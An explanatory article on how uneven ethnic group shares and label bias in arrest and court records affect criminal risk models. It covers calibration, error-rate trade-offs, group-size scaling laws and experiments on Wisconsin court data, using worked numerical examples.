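# Uneven group sizes in arrest and court records and their effect on predictive models

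## Who appears in arrest and court records, and how a model learns from them

A criminal risk model is a statistical formula that uses facts about a person to estimate the probability of a later event, most often a new arrest within a year or two. Judges consult these estimates when deciding on bail and sentences, prison staff when choosing a security level or programme, and probation officers when deciding how closely to supervise someone. Police forces use related models, which forecast crime by place, to plan patrols. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) lists policing, sentencing and incarceration among the decisions that algorithms now inform. Much of the research has focused on two American tools, COMPAS in the courts and PATTERN in the federal prisons.

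Developers fit these models to administrative data, which are records (arrests, charges, convictions) that an agency makes in the course of its work rather than for research. Some ethnic groups make up a far larger share of these records than of residents, and others hardly appear. The model is affected by how many rows each group has and, separately, by how accurately those rows measure what people did. Adding more data of the same kind can fix a shortage of rows, but it can't correct for rows that measure the wrong thing.

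### From police contact to a row of data

In an invented case, police in an English city search a 22-year-old man for drugs, find cannabis and arrest him. Prosecutors charge him, a court convicts him, and some years later an analyst turns the case into one row of a model's training data. Other people leave this process at every step, and some of them return to it repeatedly.

Most offences never lead to an arrest. Victims in the United States report only 42% of violent crimes and 32% of property crimes to the police, according to the national victim survey as quoted on a blog, Crime in America's *USDOJ-States With The Highest Rates For Violent And Property Crimes-2024*. Of the crimes they knew about, US police cleared 47.4% of the violent ones and 17.4% of the property ones in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Police clear a case when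 they make an arrest, or when something outside their control, such as the suspect's death, prevents one. Multiplying the reporting and clearance rates gives a rough estimate that one violent crime in five and one property crime in eighteen lead to an identified suspect, though the survey and the police count do not cover quite the same offences. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so whether it enters the records depends largely on whom officers search.

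In England and Wales, 66.8% of police searches in the year to March 2025 ended in no further action and 14.9% ended in arrest, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures*. The rest had a lesser outcome, such as a community resolution, which settles a minor offence without prosecution. Police searched Black people at 3.8 times the rate for White people, but the arrest rates after a search were closer, at 16.7% for Black people and 14.5% for White people. Most of the gap in arrests from searches therefore comes from the decision to search. But searches account for only a tenth of all arrests, and a fifth of arrests of Black people, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Statistics on Ethnicity and the Criminal Justice System, 2024* (2025). The other arrests begin in other ways, such as with a call from a victim.

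All these figures count events rather than people. If police search a man five times in a year, he has five chances of being arrested. Each arrest adds an entry to the file and raises the number of previous arrests listed in his later entries. Someone who carries the same drugs on a street where officers seldom search may have no entry at all.

After an arrest, police and prosecutors drop some cases and settle others out of court. In 2024 the authorities in England and Wales dealt with 1.52 million people, either by prosecuting them or out of court, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice Statistics, December 2024*. Of these, 1.31 million went before magistrates, and the remaining 200,000 or so received an out-of-court disposal. A person may face several charges from one arrest, and then appears in several rows of a file that has one row per charge.

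The court then decides whether to hold the defendant in custody until trial (remand) and, later, whether to convict. Lymperopoulou (2025), in *Ethnic inequalities in the criminal justice system*, analysed linked records from the magistrates' courts and the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases. Defendants from ethnic minorities were more likely than White British defendants to go to the Crown Court, to plead not guilty and to await trial there in custody, yet courts convicted them at similar or lower rates. Once convicted, they were more likely to go to prison. For defendants in the Black groups, imprisonment was 9% to 19% more likely after adjustment for offence type, severity and previous convictions. Conviction records and prison records from the same courts will therefore have different ethnic mixes, so an analyst's choice between them affects who appears in the data.

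Finally, the analyst creates a row of data by picking a starting date, usually the day of release, and filling the columns with what the agency knew about the man on that day: age 22, drug possession, three previous arrests, first arrest at 17. The last column holds the outcome, which is 1 if police arrested him again within two years and 0 if they did not. If they did, and a court later released him again, he gets a second row with four previous arrests.

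### Overrepresented compared with whom

A group is overrepresented when its share of the records exceeds its share of some comparison population, so the term means little unless someone names that population. The obvious choices are residents, people who offend, and the defendants whom the model will score.

A group's share of arrests is usually compared with its share of residents. In the United States, Black adults accounted for about 2.1 million of 7 million adult arrests in 2024, or 30%, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025). Black people make up about 13% of US residents. The Council, a research organisation, estimated the arrest numbers from FBI data after the federal government stopped publishing arrest rates by demographic group. The estimates do not separate out Hispanic people. In England and Wales, Black people accounted for 7% of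 arrests in the year to March 2025 and 4% of residents in the 2021 census, according to the Ministry of Justice.

The English figure may well be too low. Only 6% of the arrests with a known ethnicity were in London, where about 15% of the population lives, so many London arrests are probably missing from the count. Earlier official figures on the UK government's website Ethnicity facts and figures also suggest it is too low. In the year to March 2023, police made 20.4 arrests per 1,000 Black people and 9.4 per 1,000 White people, a ratio of 2.2, while the newer shares imply a ratio of about 1.8.

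Black adults' share of US arrests is more than twice their share of residents, but they are still a minority of the arrest records. White adults account for 4.6 million arrests, so a model fitted to the national file would be trained on roughly two records of White adults for every record of a Black adult. Asian adults and American Indian and Alaska Native adults each account for about 2% of arrests. That is more than 140,000 arrests per group nationally, but only about 200 per group in a county file of 10,000.

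Comparing a group's share of searches with its share of residents is also a poor way to judge how police treat it, because residents include small children and pensioners, whom officers seldom stop. According to the Home Office, males aged 18 to 34 are 10.8% of the population of England and Wales but 45.4% of the people searched. A group with a high proportion of young men would make up a larger share of searches than of residents even if police treated all young men alike. To judge how accurate the records are, it is better to compare them with the people who offend. Nobody has a list of those people, so researchers estimate their number from surveys of victims and offenders.

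A model's training data should be compared with the people the model will score. Black people made up 7% of defendants prosecuted in 2024 for indictable offences (those serious enough for the Crown Court), the same as their share of arrests. A developer who fits a model to national arrests and uses it on national defendants therefore has about the right proportion of Black people in the data, even if it differs from their share of residents. The same model would be a poor fit for a London court, because minority groups together account for 21% of arrests nationally but 59% in London. The national data slightly overrepresents these groups relative to their 18% share of residents, but would badly underrepresent them relative to the defendants in that court.

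### How a model is fitted and scored

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) set out the standard notation in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Here x stands for the facts in a person's row and y for the outcome, 1 or 0. The true risk r(x) is the probability that y = 1 among people with those facts. Nobody observes r(x), so the developer builds a score s(x) to approximate it.

A common form for the score is logistic regression. With a single fact and invented weights, it could read

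s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.5 + 0.2 × (number of previous arrests).

With weights of −1.5 and 0.2, the formula gives a score of 18% to someone with no previous arrests, 38% to someone with five, and 62% to someone with ten. Fitting the model means finding those two weights. For each candidate pair, the computer calculates the probability the formula gives to each row's recorded outcome, adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, and keeps the pair with the highest total. Each row contributes one term to the sum, so in a pooled model, which is fitted to all groups together, a group with 30% of the rows supplies 30% of the terms.

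That imbalance does little damage if previous arrests predict new ones equally well in every group. Where the relation differs, a single set of weights will fit some people badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of women, who go on to commit violent crime less often than men with similar criminal histories. A formula that ignores sex overestimates women's risk, and Wisconsin and other places have adopted separate tools for each sex. Ethnicity can still influence a model that leaves it out, because proxies such as postcode partly reveal it.

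To score a new defendant, staff enter the same facts into the formula, which returns a number. Many tools convert that number to a scale from 1 to 10. An agency that needs a yes-or-no answer sets a threshold and labels everyone at or above it high risk.

### Measuring the errors in a table of 100 people

Developers test a model on people whose records were not used to fit it. In an invented example, the test covers 100 released defendants, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and the model gives only two scores, 20% (low risk) and 60% (high risk).

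| Score | Group A, rearrested | Group A, not rearrested | Group B, rearrested | Group B, not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, low risk | 10 | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| 60%, high risk | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 48 | 14 | 16 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the recorded outcome. Police rearrested 36 of the 100 people, so the base rate is 36% overall, 31% in group A (22 of 70) and 47% in group B (14 of 30).

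The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model labelled high risk. In this table, 16 of the 64 people with no new arrest had the high score, so the rate is 25%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model labelled low risk, which is 12 of 36, or 33%. The share of high-risk labels that were wrong is 16 of 40, or 40%. It differs from the false positive rate because its denominator is everyone labelled high risk, rather than everyone with no new arrest.

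AUC measures ranking and needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The table contains 36 × 64 = 2,304 pairs of one person who was rearrested and one who was not. The rearrested person has the higher score in 1,152 pairs and the same score in 960, so the AUC is (1,152 + 480) / 2,304, or 0.71.

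A model is calibrated within groups if its scores match the actual rearrest rates in each group. Among people with a score of 60%, police rearrested 12 of 20 in group A and 12 of 20 in group B. Among people with a score of 20%, they rearrested 10 of 50 in group A and 2 of 10 in group B. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and its AUC is nearly the same in each (0.69 in A and 0.68 in B).

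The score's false positive rate is 17% in group A and 50% in group B, while its false negative rate is 45% in A and 14% in B. These differences arise because two-thirds of group B have the high score, compared with two-sevenths of group A, so a larger share of B's members fall above the threshold whether or not police later arrest them. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that an accurate score will produce such differences whenever risk varies between groups, and that unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence of a biased model.

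Calibration can also fail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show this with a medical model that estimated diabetes risk without using race or ethnicity. Among Asian patients whose estimated risk was 1.15%, close to 2% had diabetes.

### Three faults in the data

Training data has representation bias when its mix of groups differs from that of the people the model will be used on, or when it has too few records of a group for the model to learn from. The national model in the London court is an example of the first problem, and the 200 Asian adults in a county file may be an example of the second.

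Label bias means that a recorded outcome, such as arrest, measures the outcome of interest, such as offending, differently for different groups. If police arrest Black drug users more readily than White drug users, a model that predicts arrest will overstate Black people's rate of offending relative to White people's. The table above cannot reveal this bias. Suppose that 4 of the 12 rearrests among high scorers in group B were for drug possession that police would have missed in group A. Under equal enforcement, the rate would have been 8 in 20, or 40%, but the score of 60% still passes the calibration check because the check uses the same arrests. More data from the same police force would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, since arrests and convictions are typically the only outcomes anyone observes. They note that developers often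 predict arrests for violence instead, because they believe these follow actual offending more closely.

Outcomes can be missing from data because of an earlier decision, a problem called selective labels. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed an offence if released. All 100 people in the invented table were free, so it contains no information about people who were detained. These gaps can be larger for some groups than for others. In Ministry of Justice figures for indictable offences in England and Wales in 2024, courts were 29% more likely to remand Black defendants in custody than White defendants, though the figures do not adjust for the type of offence. A developer who drops detained defendants from the data has to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. Judges often detain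 people for reasons that are not recorded, so that assumption can be wrong even when every arrest in the data is accurate.

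## What theory says about group size, accuracy and calibration

In statistics, a loss is a penalty that grows as a score moves away from the recorded outcome. Choosing the weights with the highest total log-probability is the same as minimising one kind of loss, the log loss, averaged over all the rows. With two groups, A and B, that average splits into two parts:

pooled loss = (A's share of rows × A's average loss) + (B's share of rows × B's average loss).

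*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of training data on a sum of each group's average loss multiplied by its share of the rows. If group B has 10% of the rows and group A has the rest, reducing B's average loss by 0.09 lowers the sum by the same amount as reducing A's by 0.01. So when no single set of model weights suits both groups, the fitted weights end up close to those that suit A.

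*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss alongside a high loss in a small group. In the paper's simplest example, everyone in group A has the value −1, everyone in group B has the value 1, and the model must describe them all with one number. If the loss is the squared error, the best number is the mean, which is −0.8 when A has 90% of the rows. If the loss is the absolute error, the best number is the median, which is −1 whenever A has more than half the rows, so group B has no influence on it.

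### Two groups that look the same to the model

Suppose that police rearrest 30% of group A and 50% of group B, but that nothing in the recorded facts distinguishes the two. The model can then give only one score, s, to everyone. If m is the rearrest rate in the whole training file, the average log loss is

−[m × ln(s) + (1 − m) × ln(1 − s)].

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when m/s = (1 − m)/(1 − s), or s = m. The model therefore predicts the overall rate in its training data, which depends on the mix of groups.

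| Share of rows, A / B | Score for everyone | Error for A (true rate 30%) | Error for B (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 32% | 2 points too high | 18 points too low |
| 50 / 50 | 40% | 10 points too high | 10 points too low |
| 30 / 70 | 44% | 14 points too high | 6 points too low |

The two errors always add up to 20 points, the difference between the base rates. Overrepresenting B moves the miscalibration from B to A without reducing the total. It also raises everyone's score. If an agency labels people high risk when they score 40% or more, it will label nobody high risk using the model trained on the 90/10 file and everybody using the model trained on the 30/70 file.

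More data doesn't help if the mix stays the same, since a million rows split 90/10 still give a score of 32%. An input that distinguishes the groups would help. If group membership were an input, the model would give A 30% and B 50%, whatever their shares of the data.

A proxy for group membership corrects only part of the error. Suppose that 80% of B and 20% of A live in the same district, and that the rearrest rates are 30% for A and 50% for B wherever people live. If the file is 90% A and 10% B, the model gives people in that district a score of 36% and everyone else 31%. The average score in B rises from 32% without the proxy to 35%, which is still 15 points too low. Members of A who live in the district get scores 6 points too high, because the model gives everyone there the same score.

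Formulas that ignore sex overestimate women's risk, which is an error of this kind. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured it in COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among people with a score of seven out of ten, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five.

### When the mix makes little difference

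The harm in the example occurs because people with the same recorded facts have different rearrest rates in the two groups. A difference in overall base rates would not cause it by itself. If B's base rate is higher only because more of its members have long records, a formula that captures the shared relation between previous and new arrests will be right for both groups. Apart from chance, the fitted formula will be the same whether B supplies 10% or 70% of the rows.

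Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that if group membership adds nothing to the prediction, a developer could in theory train an accurate model on white men alone and use it for everyone. In their view, representative data tend to matter most when group membership does improve the prediction, and in those cases there is also a good argument for including it in the model. They acknowledge that representative data also help by covering the full range of facts the model will be given. And without records from the other groups, they add, it is hard to check that those facts predict the outcome in the same way for every group.

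The range of facts matters because a model can be too simple for the relation it describes. Suppose that in both groups, risk rises from 20% with no previous arrests to 50% with five, then levels off. A straight line fitted to people with up to five arrests rises by 6 points per arrest, so it predicts 80% for someone with ten, whose true risk is 50%. If nearly all the rows come from a group with short records, the line will greatly overstate the risk of people with long records, who may mostly belong to the other group. A more flexible formula would avoid this if the data had enough rows with long records to show the levelling-off.

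Arrest data give a particular reason to doubt that groups share the same relation between predictors and outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine two men, one Black and one White, who have sold drugs equally often and pose the same risk. The Black man is likely to have more drug arrests, so a formula with one weight for drug arrests will rate him as riskier. If the outcome is measured accurately, separate weights for each group easily fix this, because the model will give a drug arrest less weight for a Black defendant. If the outcome is itself a drug arrest by the same police force, it has label bias too, and separate weights can't correct that.

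### How close ordinary training comes to calibration

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that ordinary fitting brings a model closer to calibration within groups, even without a fairness rule. They compare the model with an ideal score, which is the true rate of the outcome among people in the same group with the same facts. If the model's average squared error exceeds that of the ideal score by e, the average calibration error in a group that makes up a share p of the population is at most 2 × √(e/p).

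The bound is looser for small groups, and it doubles when a group's share falls to a quarter of what it was. In the one-score example with a 90/10 mix, e = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036. The bound is therefore 13 points for A, whose actual error is 2 points, and 38 points for B, whose actual error is 18.

For squared error, Liu and colleagues divide e into three parts, which come from having too few rows, using a formula too simple for the relation, and using facts that don't reveal group membership. Only the third is present in the example. If the model is used on the same mix it was trained on, this part equals 0.0036 for the 90/10 mix, 0.0084 for 30/70 and 0.01 for 50/50. On average, then, the model comes closest to the ideal when B is nearly absent, even though B's scores are then furthest from the truth.

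Separately, the number of rows limits how well calibrated a group's scores can be. Liu and colleagues constructed cases in which no learning method can bring the calibration error below a constant divided by the square root of the number of rows in the smallest group. The standard error of a percentage shrinks at the same rate. If the true rearrest rate is 40%, the standard error is 3.5 points for an estimate from 200 people and 0.35 points for one from 20,000. Scores for the 200 Asian adults in a county file could therefore be several points off by chance alone, even if the model includes group as an input and has the right form.

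Liu and colleagues also tested the theory on 48,842 census records, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out sex and race made the scores only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. This is consistent with their condition that the missing fact must be roughly inferable from the others. The test is mild, though, because when a group is small, the intervals can overlap despite a real difference.

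### A scaling law for group size

Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's loss changes as a developer adds data:

loss in group g = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ.

Here n_g is the number of rows from the group and n is the total number of rows. Only the group's own rows can reduce the σ term of the loss, while rows from any group can reduce the τ term. The exponents p and q set how fast each term shrinks, and δ is the loss that remains however much data the developer collects. The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

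If each group has its own model, τ is zero, because no group learns from another's rows. If groups are irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects that, σ is zero and only the total number of rows matters. Rolf and colleagues also analyze an intermediate case, a linear model in which two groups share the same weights but have different baselines. Both groups' rows help to estimate the weights, but each group's baseline is estimated from its own rows. Estimating the baseline adds 1/n_g of the unavoidable squared error, or 0.5% for a group with 200 rows. A small group may therefore need few rows if only its general level of risk differs, but many more if each fact predicts risk differently for that group.

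The exponent p determines how fast the group's own error term shrinks as the group gains rows. Halving that term takes four times as many rows if p is 0.5 and 32 times as many if p is 0.2. Rolf and colleagues estimated values of p from about 0.02 to 0.54 across five datasets of images, book reviews, online courses and census records.

They also derived the mix of rows that gives the lowest average loss for the population. Each group's share of the rows should be proportional to (population share × σ²)^(1/(p + 1)). If σ is equal in both groups and p is 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the rows. Some overrepresentation of a small group can therefore improve a model, because the group's early rows reduce its loss so quickly that they lower the overall average more than further rows from the large group would.

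This advice relies on the formula's assumption that rows from another group can only help, which can fail. In the one-score example, each extra row from A pushes B's score further from the truth. Rolf and colleagues found a real case in a collection of 16,965 skin images. One study supplied 7,401 of them, all of harmless lesions. When they left that study out of the training data, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

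### Why the law is hard to fit

Rolf and colleagues warned that their estimates were unstable. In one experiment, they fitted the law to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, and used it to choose the best mix of genres for a new training set of 40,000. Across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) had even more trouble fitting the law in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They took models already trained on chest X-rays, skin images or online comments and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. When they fitted the law to men and women in the X-ray data, the estimate of τ for one sex was about 3,100, with a standard deviation of about 13,700. They attributed this to groups whose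 results did not improve as their share rose, which left no curve to fit, so they used straight lines instead.

Those lines differed greatly between groups. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. The skin model, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without any from that source. Neither a group's share of the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on the group reliably predicted which groups would gain from more rows.

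A better predictor was how far apart the model placed the two groups in its internal representation, the numbers a neural network computes from an image before making its prediction. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. Red and green digits had similar representations, and changing the mix of colours hardly affected accuracy. Digits below five were represented differently from digits of five and above, and accuracy on either set fell sharply when its share became small. This resembles the idea of a shared relation, since rows from one group can replace rows from another if the model handles both the same way.

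The finding concerns images and text, and logistic regression on a few columns has no learned representation to measure. Tests on court data are needed to show how much group shares matter in criminal records. The problem can also be invisible in accuracy figures, as in the one-score example. With a threshold of 50%, the model labels everyone low risk under both the 90/10 and the 30/70 mix, so accuracy stays at 70% in A and 50% in B even though the score differs by 12 points between the two mixes.

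### Bias, variance and noise

A developer who finds that a model does worse for one group needs to know whether more data would help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, answer by dividing each group's expected loss into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the loss that even the best possible prediction from the available facts would have. To define the other two, they imagine training the model many times on fresh samples of the same size. Bias is the loss from the distance between the average of those models and the best prediction, and variance is the loss from the scatter of the models around their average. The gap between two groups is then

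gap = |(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)|.

Bias here is a technical term for poor fit, unrelated to label bias. In the one-score example with a large 90/10 file, the squared error divides as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.2100 | 0.2500 |
| Bias | 0.0004 | 0.0324 |
| Variance | about 0 | about 0 |
| Total | 0.2104 | 0.2824 |

The noise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in B, because an outcome is hardest to predict when its probability is one half. Bias accounts for nearly half of the 0.072 gap, and a model that could see group membership would remove it. Noise accounts for the rest, and only new facts about people, such as whether they have work or housing, could reduce that part without making the predictions for A worse. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if noise differs between groups, no model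 can give them equal expected losses unless it has more information or accepts more bias or variance than the best possible model.

Variance is the term that depends directly on the number of rows, and it is largest for a small group and a flexible model. To judge whether more rows would help, Chen and colleagues train the model on random subsets of increasing size and plot each group's loss against its number of rows. They then extend the curves with a formula, which Rolf and colleagues' law later built on by adding a term for other groups' rows. If the curves are approaching the same level, more data will close the gap. If they are flattening out at different levels, the developer needs a better model or more facts about each person. The method is least certain for the small groups that most need it, because the final level is hard to estimate from a small sample.

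Chen and colleagues do not analyze errors in the recorded outcome, and none of the three terms would reveal label bias. Suppose that half of each group actually reoffends, but police catch fewer of the reoffenders in A, so the rearrest rates are 30% for A and 50% for B. Giving the model group membership would remove the bias term and make the scores perfectly calibrated to arrests. But the model would then rate B as riskier than A, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. The pooled score of 32% is too low for both groups, but it treats them alike. Correcting representation bias can therefore make the effect of label bias worse.

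### Small groups come later in training

The results so far mostly describe a model after fitting. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) showed that this process tends to learn the majority's pattern first.

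In the one-score example, suppose that training on a 90/10 file starts from a score of 10%. Both groups' rows push the score up until it reaches 30%, the right value for A. They push in opposite directions only between 30% and 32%, where the steps are small because the two pushes nearly cancel. Bachoc and colleagues proved a similar result for models with many weights. If the imbalance is strong enough, then almost everywhere a step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss. The exceptions are small regions near the points where training on the majority alone would settle, and they shrink as the imbalance grows. Training can spend a long time in these regions because the loss is nearly flat there.

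The delay is the number of extra passes through the data a model needed to reach 90% accuracy in the small group after reaching 90% overall. In a census dataset where the small group was high-income women, 3% of the rows, the delay was 416% of the initial training. A model that took 10 passes to reach the overall target would have needed about 42 more. For satellite images, with a small group of about the same share, the delay was 45%, so a group's share alone does not determine the delay. Larger networks generally had shorter delays in the image tests. XGBoost, a common method for tabular data that adds up many small decision trees, showed a similar pattern in preliminary tests.

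The census figure probably overstates the delay for an ordinary demographic group. Everyone in the small group had a high income, so the model was slow to learn a rare combination of group and outcome. A closer parallel in criminal records would be the few members of a small group whom police rearrested. The delay matters little for a logistic regression with a few input variables, since standard software keeps adjusting the weights until they stop changing. It matters more for networks and tree methods if the developer stops training once overall accuracy looks good enough.

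### Equal numbers, unequal error rates

In the earlier example of 100 defendants, a perfectly calibrated score had very different false positive and false negative rates in the two groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an identity that doesn't involve group sizes. The identity links the two error rates to the base rate and the predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who go on to have the outcome.

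For a group of N people, b is the base rate, v is the predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

1. The number of people with the outcome is bN. The model labels a share 1 − FNR of them high risk, so the number of correct high-risk labels is bN × (1 − FNR).
2. Correct labels make up a share v of all high-risk labels and wrong ones a share 1 − v. The number of wrong labels is therefore bN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − v)/v.
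3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong labels divided by the number of people without the outcome, (1 − b)N.

N cancels, leaving

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR).

The identity implies that if two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal, unless the model never wrongly labels anyone high-risk. In that case, the predictive value is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

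The next table has 1,000 people in each group, with the same base rates of 30% and 50%. This time the model uses facts that partly predict rearrest, and it gives each person a score of 20% or 60%.

| Score | A, rearrested | A, not rearrested | B, rearrested | B, not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, low risk | 150 | 600 | 50 | 200 |
| 60%, high risk | 150 | 100 | 450 | 300 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 500 | 500 |

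The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the predictive value is 60% in each. But the error rates differ, even though the groups have the same number of rows. The false positive rate is 14% in A (100 of 700) and 60% in B (300 of 500), while the false negative rate is 50% in A and 10% in B.

An agency could force the false positive rates to be equal, but if it kept the predictive value at 60%, the false negative rates would differ. For both false positive rates to be 20%, the model would have to identify 70% of the people in A who are later rearrested and only 30% of those in B, giving false negative rates of 30% and 70%.

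In the Broward County data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If both groups have equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the identity implies a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. This result is central to the dispute over whether COMPAS is biased. The identity holds even if label bias has distorted the recorded base rates, but part of the difference in error rates then comes from that bias.

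Liu and colleagues show that more data cannot remove the difference either. They measure how far each group's average score lies from the overall average among people with the same outcome. For the ideal score, this distance is at least the spread of the base rates times the share of the variation in outcomes that the facts leave unexplained. In the table, the base rates lie 10 points from the overall rate of 40%, and the scores leave 83% of the variation unexplained, so the minimum is 8.3 points. In the census test, this distance stayed well above zero as the number of training rows grew, while the difference in outcomes between racial groups at the same score shrank towards zero.

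Although group size does not appear in the identity, a change in who enters the records can still alter the error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against Black people with a low risk of violence. In the table, such a policy might add 500 people to group B, all with a score of 20%, and police later rearrest 100 of them. B's share of the records rises from 50% to 60%. Its false positive rate falls from 60% to 33%, because the same 300 false positives are now divided by 900 people without a new arrest instead of 500. The model looks fairer to B by this measure, although the scores of B's original 1,000 people have not changed and 500 more people have a criminal record.

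## Experiments that change group sizes in Wisconsin court records

In theory, a group's share of the training data can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether people with the same recorded facts reoffend at the same rate in every group. Testing which is true of criminal records requires many cases from several groups. The Broward County file, which most researchers use, has 3,175 Black and 2,103 White defendants but only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. For *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) built a far larger file from the public records of Wisconsin's circuit courts. They varied the training data while keeping the type of model the same.

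### The court file

The file contains 1,476,967 criminal cases from 2000 to 2018 that ended in conviction, one per row. Li and colleagues matched defendants across cases by name and date of birth, and used records going back to 1970 to count each person's previous felonies, misdemeanours and criminal traffic offences, such as drunk driving.

White defendants (labeled Caucasian in the court records) account for 65.3% of the cases, and Black defendants (labeled African American) account for 22.5%. Black people make up 6% of Wisconsin's residents, according to a figure quoted in *Judging Disparities* (Ash and Marangon, 2024), a study of sentencing in the same courts. The Black share of cases is therefore almost four times the Black share of residents.

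The outcome is 1 if Wisconsin's court records show that the person committed another offence within two years of the judgment. This excludes offences in other states and any that never reached a court. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023), who released the data in *WCLD*, warn that convictions do not faithfully represent criminality. None of the experiments can separate a real difference in reoffending from a difference in enforcement.

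People in custody have little chance to reoffend. Li and colleagues had no jail records to show who was free, so they treated the outcome as missing if the sentence was longer than 180 days. This removed 12.9% of Black defendants' cases and 6.7% of White defendants' cases, which lowers the Black share of the usable rows to about 21.4%. Cases with shorter sentences stayed in the data, although someone who serves six months has only 18 months left to reoffend. Ash and Marangon found that courts jailed 48% of Black and 37% of White defendants, so this lost time probably lowers the recorded reoffending rate more for Black defendants.

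To check their choice of cut-off, Li and colleagues raised it to two years and extended each follow-up period by the length of the sentence. Fewer outcomes were missing (8.2% for Black defendants and 3.7% for White defendants), but recorded reoffending fell by about a percentage point or less in each group and the models performed almost the same. This suggests that the choice of cut-off made little difference, though both versions leave out the people with the longest sentences.

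The race labels, which come from the agency that filed the case, also contain errors. About 5% of defendants had two races recorded across their cases, one of them Caucasian, and Ash and colleagues assigned these people to the other recorded race. Only someone with at least two cases can have conflicting labels, so this rule moves repeat defendants out of the White group. It probably raises the recorded reoffending rates of the minority groups somewhat, and the effect could be largest in the smallest groups.

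### Results for each group

Li and colleagues first trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. Both models used sex, type of offence, the three counts of previous offences, age at judgment and age at first offence, but not race. A score above 50% counted as high risk.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
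| Cases | 964,922 | 333,036 | 101,607 | 63,862 | 13,540 |
| Share of cases | 65.3% | 22.5% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Base rate | 40.3% | 46.4% | 38.8% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| **XGBoost** | | | | | |
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 64.6% | 65.7% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| AUC | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.708 |
| False positive rate | 21.6% | 24.5% | 20.2% | 32.7% | 22.0% |
| False negative rate | 51.1% | 47.9% | 56.7% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
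| Labelled high risk | 32.6% | 37.3% | 29.1% | 48.0% | 32.8% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | | | |
| Accuracy | 65.6% | 62.1% | 65.4% | 60.3% | 67.4% |
| AUC | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.656 | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| False positive rate | 14.8% | 16.7% | 12.9% | 24.0% | 13.9% |
| False negative rate | 63.3% | 62.4% | 69.0% | 51.9% | 63.5% |
| Labelled high risk | 23.6% | 26.4% | 19.9% | 37.6% | 22.4% |

Accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with group size. With both models, it is highest for Asian defendants, the smallest group, and lowest for Native American defendants, the next smallest. The Asian figure is less certain than the others, and with XGBoost its 95% confidence interval (66.5% to 68.7%) just overlaps the one for White defendants, but there is no sign that accuracy is lower for the smallest group.

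The accuracy ranking is much closer to the ranking by base rate. A model that labelled everybody low risk would be correct for 62% of Asian defendants and 54% of Black defendants, because a smaller share of Asian defendants reoffended. Compared with giving everyone in a group the same label, whichever is more accurate, XGBoost adds 5 percentage points of accuracy for Asian defendants, 7 for White and Native American defendants, and 11 for Black defendants. So the model hasn't necessarily learned the most about the groups for which it is most accurate.

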